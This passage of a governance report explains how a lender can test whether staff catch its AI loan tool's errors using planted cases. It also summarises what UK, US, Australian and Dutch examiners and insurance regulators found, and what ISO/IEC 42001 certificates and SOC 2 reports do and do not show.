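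| The tool counted a loan that the applicant had repaid | 15 | 14 |
| The tool counted the same debt twice | 15 | 13 |
| The tool missed a second income because a page was not in the file | 15 | 7 |
| **Total** | **60** | **48** |

In the last type of planted error, the application form mentions a second job but the file contains no payslip from it. A reviewer catches the error if she asks for the missing payslip. The lender has to define what counts as a catch for each type before the test starts, or managers will be tempted to count near misses as catches.

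A reviewer who overturned every recommendation would catch all 60 errors, so the lender also needs 60 invented files in which the decline is correct. If the reviewers confirm all of these, the lender can be 95% confident that they wrongly overturn fewer than about 5% of similar cases. Including correct files also means that a reviewer who recognises an invented application still has to work out whether the recommendation is wrong. Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms because the airport's system did not record them separately.

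The 120 invented files would make up just under 4% of the reviewers' cases and, at 20 minutes each, take about 40 hours. Before using them, the lender can mix some with real files and ask a colleague from another team to pick out the fakes. If the colleague can spot them, the reviewers probably can too.

### Keeping the test away from customers

Testing reviewers with invented applicants is safer than changing the tool's recommendation on a live application. Using a live application takes less effort, but the lender might turn down a real person if the reviewer misses the error. Testers can write the invented applicants' files from scratch or adapt closed applications by changing the names, employers and amounts. Adapted files are more realistic, but they reuse data that people supplied to get a loan, so the legal department has to approve this method first.

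Someone outside the lending department keeps the list of planted cases, and the systems enforce a few rules:

- The mailing system cannot send a letter for a planted case, whatever the reviewer decides.
- The credit bureau receives no query, because a search could appear on the record of a real person with the same name.
- Any telephone number in the file reaches the tester, in case a reviewer calls the employer.
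- The lender leaves planted cases out of its override rate and its weekly comparison of recommendations with letters.

Before the quarter starts, the tester runs one planted case through the whole process and checks that no letter comes out. The lender should also stop the test when reviewers are already overloaded, because the planted cases might make them rush real applications and harm the applicants the test was meant to protect.

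### What reviewers are told

The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that the system was monitoring them. The lender should likewise tell its reviewers that planted cases exist, roughly how common they are and what managers will do with the results, but not which files they are. The reviewers would probably find out about the planted cases anyway, since six people in one department will talk to each other about an applicant whose employer does not exist.

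Reviewers may be more careful if they know about the test. If the lender plants cases throughout the year, the extra care is a benefit and the results show how reviewers normally work, but a single announced test in the week before an audit shows only how they worked that week.

The lender should tell each reviewer the correct answer soon after she decides a planted case, while she still remembers the file. The airport researchers warn that screeners who meet threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that no image is present. Loan reviewers could similarly start looking for test cases and relax when a file seems genuine. The lender can reduce this risk by also telling reviewers about real errors that colleagues have caught, and by retiring each planted file after everyone has discussed it.

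### Reading a score of 80%

The reviewers caught 48 of the 60 planted errors, or 80%. With so few cases, luck could have moved that figure by several points in either direction. A standard formula for the 95% interval, where p is the observed share, n is the number of planted errors and z is 1.96, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The lender's reviewers caught 80% of 60 planted errors, so the interval for their catch rate runs from about 68% to 88%. If the lender had planted 240 errors and the reviewers had caught the same share, it would run from about 75% to 85%.

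The interval accounts only for chance, and the choice of which errors to plant can affect the result more. The reviewers caught 41 of the 45 errors of the first three types (91%), but only 7 of the 15 that involved a missing page (47%). If missing pages caused 70% of the errors the tool makes in real use, the same reviewers would catch about 60% of all such errors. The lender should report the result for each type along with the total.

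Review times help explain the 12 misses. A miss after 30 seconds suggests that the reviewer didn't read the file, perhaps because she had 40 that day. More training would do little about that. A miss after 20 minutes suggests a problem with the reviewer's training or with the screen.

The lender can also compare the planted errors with real ones. Suppose blind second decisions for the same quarter show that reviewers missed 80% of the tool's own errors. They missed only 20% of the planted ones, so the ratio of the two miss rates is 4. Ghanem proposes this ratio as a measure of independence. A ratio of 1 means that the checker misses the machine's own errors no more often than other errors, and a higher ratio means that the checker and the machine tend to fail on the same cases. At the lender, a ratio of 4 could also mean that the planted errors were too easy, or that reviewers recognised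 them. Whichever explanation is right, the lender can tell an auditor that its reviewers caught 48 of 60 planted errors of four stated types, and show the files, but it can't say that they catch 80% of the tool's errors.

### Judging individual reviewers

Ten planted cases per reviewer are too few to rank the reviewers, though managers will want to know who missed the 12 errors. Even if all six had the same 80% chance of catching each error, there would be a 54% chance that at least one of them caught six or fewer out of ten.

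Buser and colleagues studied this problem using reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in ability. They needed roughly 100 projected images per screener for a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for judging groups. When a result has consequences for a person, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8. On average, reaching 0.8 took 214 images per screener within half a year, and reaching 0.9 took 481.

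They also confirmed that a standard formula predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test. If a test has reliability r and the tester makes it k times as long, the new reliability is:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the lender's reviewers differed about as much as the screeners did, cutting a test from 100 cases to ten (k = 0.1) would reduce its reliability from 0.7 to about 0.19. Most of the difference between two reviewers' scores would then be noise. At ten planted errors per reviewer each quarter, the lender would need two and a half years to reach 100 and more than five to reach 214, and by then the reviewers and the tool would both have changed.

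A very low score needs an explanation, because a reviewer who catches 80% of errors overall has less than a 0.1% chance of catching three or fewer out of ten. Her manager should first check her review records, her workload and what her screen displayed, since she may have received the hardest files or been unable to open the payslips.

Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, and the European Union requires extra training for those below a set threshold. The lender has far fewer cases per person and needs its reviewers' cooperation, so it should use ordinary individual scores only for coaching. A reviewer who fears for her job could overturn every doubtful decline. She would score higher on the planted errors but approve loans that people can't afford.

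## What regulators and public auditors found when they checked

A company can plant errors to measure how well its reviewers catch them, but outside examiners have mostly started with simpler questions, such as which tools an organisation uses and what its staff do with the results. Five examinations from 2025 and 2026 show what kinds of evidence examiners asked for and how often organisations didn't have it.

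### British employers and their fit scores

Between March 2025 and January 2026, more than 30 employers told the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, how they used automated tools to recruit staff. *Recruitment rewired* presents the ICO's conclusions. The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO stresses that this was not an audit or investigation. Its staff reviewed privacy notices and impact assessments and heard how hiring managers worked. They did not name any employers or tools, or study what happened to candidates.

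Employers with poor practices could have declined to take part, so the sample may make British employers look better than they are. It also can't be used to estimate what percentage of employers make solely automated decisions. The ICO concludes only that "many" employers using these tools probably do.

A common type of tool scores each candidate's suitability, or "fit", based on written answers, tests or interviews. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. Reading each one for five minutes would take one person more than 20 working weeks, so such a company would understandably want a tool, and its managers might not read everything.

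Most employers regarded their tools as decision support, because managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and picked candidates themselves. The ICO did not consider this enough. Employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

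The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. She was trained to review every score, but she concentrates on the green candidates, reviews some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red candidates' rejections solely automated, even though a person made them. It accepts the human involvement as meaningful in a second example, where a recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, can also consult CVs, and then decides each case.

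The manager's training was correct and she read the successful candidates' files properly, so neither her training record nor those files would have revealed the problem. An auditor of a process like this should sample the rejections, especially those with the lowest scores.

The lender's reviewers could fall into the same habit with recommended declines. If the screen showed how far each applicant fell below the tool's threshold, reviewers might study the borderline cases and confirm the other declines with little review. The auditor can check for this by comparing review times for applicants just below the threshold and applicants far below it.

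The ICO did accept one kind of automatic rejection. Some employers first asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant had the right to work in the UK, and filtered out anyone who gave the wrong answer. The ICO views this as enforcing a fixed rule, not making a decision, because the system doesn't analyse the candidate. By the same reasoning, the lender could probably turn away applicants under 18 automatically. Its loan tool is different because it works out people's income from their documents.

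In earlier work on developers, the ICO had noted that many of them did not design or market their tools for making decisions. Employers now appear to be using such tools to make decisions. They did not need to approve a new use, because a tool's recommendations become decisions once managers stop reading the files.

Employers who wrongly believed that people made their decisions also lacked the legal safeguards for automated decisions. Some began processing applicants' data without first completing an impact assessment, and many of the assessments the ICO reviewed fell short of the legal minimum. However, many employers already had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection, which the ICO considers a good basis to build on.

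The ICO told employers either to make human involvement meaningful for every candidate or to let the tool decide and provide the safeguards. It announced no penalties with the report, but DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) describes the report as a strong signal that enforcement may follow.

### New York's hiring law

In New York City, an employer's view of its own tool can determine whether Local Law 144 applies. The law, in force since July 2023, covers automated tools used in hiring and promotion. Employers that use one must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

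The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of that enforcement in December 2025. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same 32. These are possible breaches, not rulings, and one company could account for several.

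The auditors checked the department's results by reperformance, reviewing the companies themselves and comparing the findings. They also tested how the city handled complaints. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* mentions 12 test calls to 311, the city's helpline, and only two complaints in two years.

The auditors had reason to doubt that having only two complaints meant employers were obeying the law. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had trouble identifying breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post a bias audit. Job applicants were often unaware of the tools for the same reason. People rarely complain about tools they don't know about, so a department that relies on complaints will mostly miss the employers that disclose nothing.

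DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective" and criticised both complaint handling and the accuracy of compliance reviews. The audit made 13 recommendations. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agreed to most of them.

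Better enforcement would not fix the problem with the law's definition, which covers a tool only if its output substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes NYC's AI Bias Audit Law* explains that an employer can therefore properly regard itself as not covered by the law as long as human managers play the predominant role.

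The employer makes that assessment itself and does not have to publish it. Soon after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black could find only five companies that had published audit results (*NYC AI Audit Law*). In a larger search, reported in Consumer Reports' *New Research*, student researchers spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

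Those figures don't show that the employers with missing audits broke the law, because employers have so much discretion over whether it covers them. *Null Compliance* (2024) takes its title from this problem. One employer may use no tool, another may use one that its managers often overrule, and a third may let the tool decide, but their websites would look the same. An inspector could tell the second from the third only by examining how managers reached their decisions, and the ICO's findings suggest that employers often misjudge this themselves.

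The audits that employers did publish may also give too favourable a picture. Most of those in the Consumer Reports study showed no breach of federal regulators' rule of thumb for bias, yet the study cites forthcoming research suggesting that many hiring tools would fail it. One explanation is that employers with bad results are more likely to decide that the law doesn't cover them, though the published audits alone can't prove this. The audits are also hard to use as evidence. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 they could find up to early November 2024, and report extensive difficulty finding them and extracting information from them.

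### AI models at the Australian Taxation Office

The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) had much better access than the ICO. It examined how the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) governs its AI by reading records and emails, meeting officials, having staff demonstrate their systems and analysing selected models. The audit was published in February 2025 and cost about A$893,000. The ANAO looked most closely at 14 models that the ATO put into use between July 2023 and May 2024, and at the models the ATO uses to assess claims for work-related expenses.

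The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) provided a list of 43 models it had built and was using. It also kept a register of eight public generative AI tools approved for staff and the permitted uses of each. But the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) found that the ATO lacked sufficient central oversight of its use of AI, and suggested a register covering all of it. The ANAO advises other agencies that such a register could include each system's role in decision-making.

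The ATO's own rules required a data ethics assessment for its models, but in August 2024, 74% of the 43 models had no completed assessment. For the lender, this would be like leaving the impact assessment field blank in three out of four register entries. Auditors can easily test an organisation against its own rules, because the organisation can't dispute the standard.

The ANAO found that, for the 14 recent models, the ATO had largely defined the problem each was meant to solve, assigned roles and documented its consultations. But the ATO had no clearly defined process for testing, reviewing and approving a model, and there were gaps in how it had assessed privacy, security and legal questions. As a result, it could not always show on what basis someone had decided that a model was ready.

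The auditors found no evidence that the ATO regularly tracked the performance of the 14 models after it began using them. It had done some monitoring of the models for work-related expenses, but its reports had no baseline, so they could not show what difference the models had made. The ATO had a policy on public generative AI tools but did not report to its governance bodies on whether staff followed it.

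The ATO already knew some of this. In an internal review in April 2024, it had rated its framework for AI as less mature than those for data, analytics and automation. Five months later, it told the auditors that priorities and limited resources had slowed the work. An internal review like this is good evidence that an organisation looks for its own weaknesses, but it also makes it harder to explain why those weaknesses remain.

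The ANAO concluded that the ATO's arrangements were "partly effective" and made seven recommendations, including one to complete the missing ethics assessments. The ATO accepted all seven (ATO, 2025). It planned to have an AI policy by December 2025 and organisation-wide monitoring of its models by December 2026.

The audit offers less evidence about human review. The ANAO reports that none of the 43 models makes fully automated decisions, and quotes the ATO's public statement that a human always makes decisions affecting its clients. But none of the audit's three criteria concerned how carefully officials examine what a model flags, so the audit is not proof that people review the ATO's decisions. The Auditor-General, Caralee McLiesh, writes in the foreword that the office will keep focusing on governance while it learns to test more deeply how AI tools work in practice.

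The list of 43 also excludes analytics based on fixed rules, which the ATO does not count as AI. A program that uses fixed rules to select tax returns would therefore not be on it. The Dutch data protection authority asked its country's tax administration about this kind of program.

### The Dutch tax authority's selection tools

The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, has more than 100 tools that select tax returns and applications for officials to check by hand. Only a few involve machine learning. A tool might flag a return in which a taxpayer deducts mortgage costs for the first time, because such returns often contain mistakes.

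On 6 March 2025, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sent the tax authority detailed questions about every such tool. The regulator received the answers on 17 April and also met with officials. In a letter of 8 August, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), it urgently requested a plan to test all the tools against the law, including Article 22 of the GDPR.

An annex to that letter, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), gives the results of the questionnaire.

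| Question | The tax authority's answers |
|---|---|
| When did the tool come into use? | Unknown for more than 15%; the oldest dates from 1994 or 1995 |
| What are the selection criteria based on? | General experience for 40%; not recorded for almost 15% |
| Does a person intervene? | Yes for more than 75%; no for almost 15%; unknown for the rest |
| Is there a data protection impact assessment? | Yes for fewer than 10% |
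| Has anyone tested the tool for bias? | Yes for a very small number |

The regulator rejected general experience as a justification for treating some taxpayers differently from others. It wants each criterion to be based on validated research or directly on the law, with the reasons recorded. It was willing to accept some of the tax authority's examples, and considers that a rule comparing a return with figures from employers or banks can normally be justified. It does not consider sending a case to a team with specialist knowledge a sufficient reason by itself for different treatment.

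The tax authority said afterwards that it had more documentation, but some of it was still in development and some was not yet in use. The regulator did not take this material into account. A company that responds to an examiner with a draft policy can expect the examiner to disregard it too.

The regulator did not treat "yes" as proof of meaningful human intervention either, and told the tax authority to find out whether the intervention was meaningful for the tools that involved a person. For the others, the tax authority had to establish whether the tool led automatically to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. If it didn't, a human check beforehand might not be necessary. This matters for selection tools because an ordinary extra check of a tax return does not normally affect someone significantly.

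That can change when the organisation reuses the result. The regulator warns that effects can quickly become significant if the tax authority keeps the profiles of people it has flagged as risks, or shares them for other decisions or with other public bodies. Passing a flag to another agency may be unacceptable even if using it to prompt one extra check is acceptable. The lender has a similar problem when marketing uses its recommendations, because an applicant could lose a credit card offer over a recommendation that no reviewer has yet examined.

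The government did not contest the findings. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2025), a 10 September letter to parliament, State Secretary Heijnen agreed that the tax authority needed enough information to show that its tools were lawful. He called the tools essential for processing large numbers of returns and listed work already under way, including bias measurements and instructions for testing existing rules. He promised a plan by 1 December.

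Belastingdienst's *PID Selectie-instrumenten* (2025) arrived on time. It covers 102 tools and ranks them by the sensitivity of the data, the age of the tool, whether a person intervenes and how many returns it affects. Four tools received very high priority and nine high priority. The tax authority could not yet rank 23 of the tools because its inventory lacked the number of returns they affected.

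The plan also estimates that reconstructing missing evidence will take 12,550 working days in 2026 and 9,200 in 2027, roughly 100 years of work for one person, or about one year per tool. In the first phase, a data protection impact assessment alone would take 128 days per tool. The estimate does not include correcting past decisions based on tools that fail the test, which the plan expressly excludes.

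On 23 February 2026, the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, replied in *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026), calling the plan a solid basis but warning that delays could lead to heavier enforcement. The tax authority aims to finish testing the riskiest tools by 31 December 2026 and to correct any defects after that.

The regulator's main objection on human review, set out in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten*, was that the tax authority's definition relied heavily on whether an official could judge if the tool had been right to select a case. The regulator also wants the official to be able to decide the case itself, with all the relevant information and the power to change the outcome. At the lender, a reviewer who checks only that the tool applied the 40% limit correctly would meet the tax authority's definition. To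 meet the regulator's, she would also have to be able to approve the loan when the applicant sends a payslip that was not in the tool's data.

The regulator now requires monthly progress reports and the results of individual tests, and carries out its own follow-up checks. It also told the tax authority to check the quality of its own tests, which should prevent the 102 tests from becoming mere paperwork.

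### What insurance examiners ask

In the United States, state insurance regulators are working on a standard set of questions that would produce this kind of information from the start. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the states coordinate their rules, drafted an AI Systems Evaluation Tool and began a pilot with 12 states in 2026. Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* describes its four parts, called exhibits:

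- Exhibit A asks how much AI the insurer uses.
- Exhibit B covers its governance and how it assesses risk.
- Exhibit C asks for details of each high-risk system.
- Exhibit D covers the data behind the systems.

Some states added the tool to scheduled examinations, while others sent it out as a separate questionnaire, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. Mondaq's *What to do if you receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* advises insurers that regulators may tailor the questions and that participation may be mandatory. This gives examiners more power than the ICO had over its volunteers. NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) describes the aim as understanding how insurers use AI and whether their governance may be effective, and states can still take other action during the pilot.

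Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, reports in *NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot*, its account of a session on the pilot, that regulators want real cases in which a person challenged, changed or stopped an AI output, not only a policy on human review. They also want an inventory that shows which decisions each system affects and how much autonomy it has. For AI agents, an insurer should be able to show that it can test a vendor's changes, stop the system and return it to a safe state.

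A real case is much better evidence than a policy, because an examiner can trace it through the records. But if the company picks the case, it proves only that someone intervened once, and doesn't show how many errors reviewers missed. The examiner should ask for a list of all the overrides and choose some from it, along with some cases in which the reviewer agreed with the tool.

The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, suggested that the regulators' questions leave out algorithms that do not make decisions autonomously. The regulators refused because such systems still influence decisions, according to minutes of a December 2025 meeting (NAIC, 2026). The proposal would have given insurers an option similar to one that New York's employers already have. An insurer could have kept a tool out of the examination by stating that a person makes the final decision, and examiners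 might never have tested that statement.

Other objections concerned the work involved. In NAIC-published comments on an earlier draft, one group asked the regulators to drop Exhibit D, calling it an overly burdensome manual process with unclear and very broad questions. Several trade groups complained in a joint letter about "the lack of detail and guidance" on the pilot, according to JD Supra's *NAIC Fall Meeting Lineup*. *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, 2025) also reports heavy criticism from the industry.

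The complaint about vague questions has some merit. If one insurer counts every spreadsheet formula as AI and another counts only language models, an examiner can't compare their answers to Exhibit A. The Dutch regulator found a similar problem within a single organisation, where some departments described criteria set by a team of experts as "general experience" and others as "scientific or legal" justification. US regulators planned to revise the tool in the autumn and consider version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's meeting in November.

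### How the examiners' requests compare

| Examiner | Access | Evidence about the tools | Evidence about human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | Voluntary engagement with over 30 employers | Impact assessments, privacy notices and bias checks | How managers treat each candidate, including those with low scores |
| New York State Comptroller | Its own review of 32 companies and test calls | Bias audits and notices | Employers judge for themselves whether people play the main role |
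| ANAO | Records, emails, meetings and system walkthroughs | Registers, ethics assessments, approvals and monitoring | Not among the three audit criteria |
| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | Written answers on more than 100 tools, and meetings | The reason for each selection criterion | Whether someone intervenes and can change the outcome |
| NAIC pilot states | Examinations or questionnaires | Inventory, governance, high-risk systems and data | Real cases in which a person changed or stopped an output |

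Organisations in Australia and the Netherlands that couldn't produce an assessment or a justification received findings against them. In New York, an employer that published nothing might have been breaking the law or exempt from it, and the city usually couldn't tell which. This is because New York's law applies only after an employer has decided that a tool plays a large enough part in its decisions. The Dutch regulator instead asked about every selection tool, whether or not a person was involved, and only then considered what the law required for each.

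The lender should therefore prepare its evidence in the Dutch order, listing every tool that influences a decision, including simple rules, and recording who intervenes for each one and what that person can change. If the lender believes a tool falls outside a particular law, it should give its reasons in the same file, so that an examiner who disagrees already knows the tool exists.

What examiners could find out also depended on their access. The ICO learned from employers' own accounts that low-scoring candidates got little attention, but it couldn't measure how often this happened. The ANAO had the ATO's records, so it could establish that about 32 assessments were missing. The Comptroller's auditors found the department's mistakes by repeating its work, and an examiner could do the same with a sample of the applications the lender declined.

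None of the five appears to have asked what share of a tool's errors the reviewers catch. The ICO came closest when it asked employers how they kept managers from relying too heavily on scores, but most of the evidence it received was about procedures. The lender could answer the same question with the results of its planted errors, including the eight missing pages that its reviewers overlooked.

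## Certificates and assurance reports

Regulators examine few companies, so customers who want proof about an AI tool usually ask for a certificate or an accountant's report. The lender's provider has a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, and a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant tests a service company's controls. These documents can save the lender a lot of work, but they describe the provider's organisation, not what the lender's staff do with the tool.

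### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, the set of policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to govern AI. A certificate confirms that the organisation's system meets the standard.

The company chooses how much of its work the certificate covers. ISO/IEC (2023) requires an organisation to set and document the boundaries of its management system, but allows them to cover only part of the organisation. If the lender sought a certificate for its personal lending department alone, the auditor would have no reason to visit marketing, where staff export the tool's recommendations every month. The lender could earn the certificate honestly while its staff used the tool for a purpose the lender never approved.

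The scope statement also gives the company's role. *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, from Sensiba, an American firm that carries out these audits, gives two sample statements. Both describe the company as an AI provider with one named product. A certificate with this wording covers how the provider deploys, monitors and improves its product, but not how customers use it.

A second document, the statement of applicability, lists the controls the company considers necessary and its reasons for including or excluding each one. The standard's Annex A offers a list to choose from, and a company may leave some of these controls out or add its own. One of Sensiba's samples refers to the statement only by version number and date. A customer therefore has to ask for the statement itself to find out whether the company included the controls on use:

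- A.9.2 requires documented processes for the responsible use of AI systems.
- A.9.3 requires documented objectives for responsible use.
- A.9.4 requires the organisation to use each system according to its intended uses and the accompanying documentation.

A.9.4 comes closest to the claim of limited use, but the provider normally defines a tool's intended use. Read literally, A.9.4 could allow the lender to use the loan tool for business loans if the provider also sells it for that purpose. An auditor would have a better case under A.9.2, because the lender would be ignoring its own register.

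The standard deals with human review less directly. A company can set an objective under A.9.3 that a person reviews every decline, and then fail to meet it. ISO/IEC notes that controls may not always have the intended effect.

### How certifiers audit

Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for auditing management systems. In the first stage of the audit, they read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready. In the second, they interview staff and sample records to see whether the company follows its system and whether the system works. The certificate lasts three years. Certifiers return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which usually covers only part of the system, and audit the whole system again before the certificate expires.

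The second stage does test operation, but it has to cover everything from staff training to supplier contracts, so an auditor might have time to read only five of the lender's 3,000 reviews. Even if all five were sound, up to 45% of the 3,000 could be unsound, at 95% confidence.

A company can also be certified despite known weaknesses. It must correct any major nonconformity (a serious failure to meet the standard) before it receives the certificate, but for a minor one it needs only a correction plan that the certifier accepts. The certificate doesn't list these findings, so a customer should also ask for the audit report.

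Since July 2025, bodies that certify AI management systems have had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which, according to IEC (2025), adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1. The British standards body, BSI, explains in *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) that certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria because the market is new. The standard also covers conflicts of interest, the scope of certification and how long an audit should take, and includes a template for the certificate (ISO/IEC (2025)).

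Certification started before these rules existed. Sensiba reports that ANAB, an American body that accredits certifiers, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024. That was ten months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, so a customer with an early certificate should ask whether the certifier has since adopted the new standard.

### The evidence one auditor asks for

Teleport's *ISO 42001 Evidence* is a detailed account by a certified ISO 42001 auditor with over 15 years of compliance experience. Teleport sells software that controls and records access to computer systems, which may explain why the article focuses on access records.

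The auditor begins with access reviews, in which a company checks who has access to an AI system and removes anyone who should no longer have it. The company needs to produce its last three reviews, because it could have done a single recent one just for the audit. The auditor rejects a review if it doesn't show who carried it out, when, and what source they compared the accounts with. If an account disappears between two reviews without a recorded request, the auditor counts that as a separate finding.

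The auditor expects records linking an approved change to the person or program that released it. Companies can test themselves by picking two releases from the last quarter and reconstructing them from the records alone. For event logs, the auditor chooses an event and asks the company to reconstruct it from them. Activity that nobody can trace to a particular person, account or program does not count. In a health privacy audit, one organisation had investigated a data breach properly but couldn't prove that it had told the affected person.

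To assess intended use under A.9.4, the auditor asks how the company defines an authorised user and enforces that definition. Good evidence includes permission settings, access approvals, logs of who connected and records of blocked attempts. All of this evidence concerns who uses a tool, so a loan reviewer with a valid account who ran a business loan under the personal loan code would pass all these checks.

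In the auditor's best example, which concerns human review, an organisation's AI tool produced a daily status report and sent it straight to users. On the day the auditor looked, the report made no sense, and nobody had noticed because nobody had the job of checking it. The auditor would expect a certifier to treat this as a major nonconformity. Certification work can therefore expose a missing review, though a careless review is harder to detect.

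The auditor asks when the reviewer last flagged an anomaly, to tell a real review from a formality. If the answer is "never", the auditor considers the review "simply a sign-off". A careful reviewer of an accurate tool could fail this test, because they may have had no errors to find. The test would also pass a reviewer of a poor tool who flagged one anomaly and missed 20.

Sensiba's article supports the general approach, listing interviews, system tests and document reviews as ways to collect evidence. Sensiba also earns money from these audits, and it doesn't describe which records it rejects. The specific grounds for rejection therefore come from only one auditor's account, and other certifiers may use different ones.

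### What a SOC 2 report adds

In a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) examination, an independent accountant tests a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The company designs these controls itself. Fitzgerald (2026) explains in *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* that the current 61 criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory.

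A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers their operation over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists each test with its result. Suppose the provider states that a manager approves every update to the loan tool's model. For a Type 1 report, the accountant might read the procedure and look at the approval form. For a Type 2, she would also check a sample of the period's updates for approvals, which could reveal an update that went live without one. Nexurion's *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2* recommends that many companies plan directly for a Type 2 and get a Type 1 first only if timing, a customer's requirement or practical circumstances justify it.

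The main advantage of a Type 2 report over an ISO certificate is that it includes test results, so readers can see what the accountant tested and what failed. A certificate holder gives its customers only a page or two.

The criteria leave out much of both claims. The access criteria help show who could open a system, but not what they used it for. A privacy criterion requires a company to use personal information only for stated purposes, which is close to the claim of limited use, but the provider may not have included the privacy category. The processing integrity criteria concern whether processing is complete, accurate and authorised, and a company could meet them without anyone reading an AI recommendation before it takes effect. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* adds that traditional SOC reports do not validate a model's logic or check it for bias.

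### AI in the new criteria

The AICPA had no AI-specific SOC 2 criteria in force as of 5 December 2026, but it published a draft revision in October. The draft covers AI governance, model monitoring, the disclosure of AI-generated outputs and the risks of automated decisions, according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026). The public can comment until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the new criteria, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, but companies may adopt them earlier.

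Fitzgerald cites an analysis that found AI in 17 of the 50 proposed criteria. One deals with AI tools that staff use without permission, and another with models bought from outside suppliers. Both would be relevant to the claim of limited use. However, AI appears only in "points of focus", which are suggestions for the auditor, not individual requirements. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* describes the existing points of focus the same way. A company without a control against unapproved AI tools could therefore receive a clean report if the auditor concluded that it met the criterion in other ways.

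Companies can already extend the SOC 2 report. The audit firm Schellman describes a "SOC 2+" report in which the accountant also tests the 38 controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001. The lender could then read how the accountant tested the provider's controls on responsible use, which an ISO certificate alone wouldn't include.

The AICPA has also partnered with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to offer a certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents. Under AIUC-1, testers run thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents and repeat the tests at least every quarter, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026), a company announcement. This should reveal more than a yearly policy review about whether an agent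 stays within its limits, but it doesn't test the people who review the agent's output. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* cautions that the certificate's value will depend on how well its structure, governance and market acceptance hold up.

### Reading the provider's report

Most of what the lender needs from a SOC 2 report comes after the opinion at the front, which is the part customers most often read.

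| Part of the report | What the lender should check | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in scope | Whether the description names the loan tool | The report covers only the provider's document scanner |
| Period | Whether it includes the quarter in question | The period ended on 30 June |
| Subcontractors | Whether the accountant tested the company that hosts the model | The report excludes the host |
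| Exceptions | What failed, and in how many of the items tested | Two of 25 model updates had no approval |
| Customer's controls | What the provider assumes the lender does | The lender has never reviewed its list of accounts |

Gaps between reporting periods are common. Baker Tilly gives the example of a nine-month report that leaves three months of the year uncovered. If the provider's report runs from October 2025 to June 2026, no accountant has tested the controls for the lender's third quarter. The provider may offer a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed since June. The lender should file this letter as the provider's own claim.

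Exceptions can appear in a report with a clean opinion, because the accountant may decide that other controls make up for the failure. The lender has to judge them for its own purposes. Two missing approvals among 25 updates is a failure rate of 8%, but with such a small sample the true rate could be as high as 23%, at 95% confidence. The lender's approval depends on the model version, so it should compare the provider's list of updates with its own log and find out whether either unapproved update affected its applicants.

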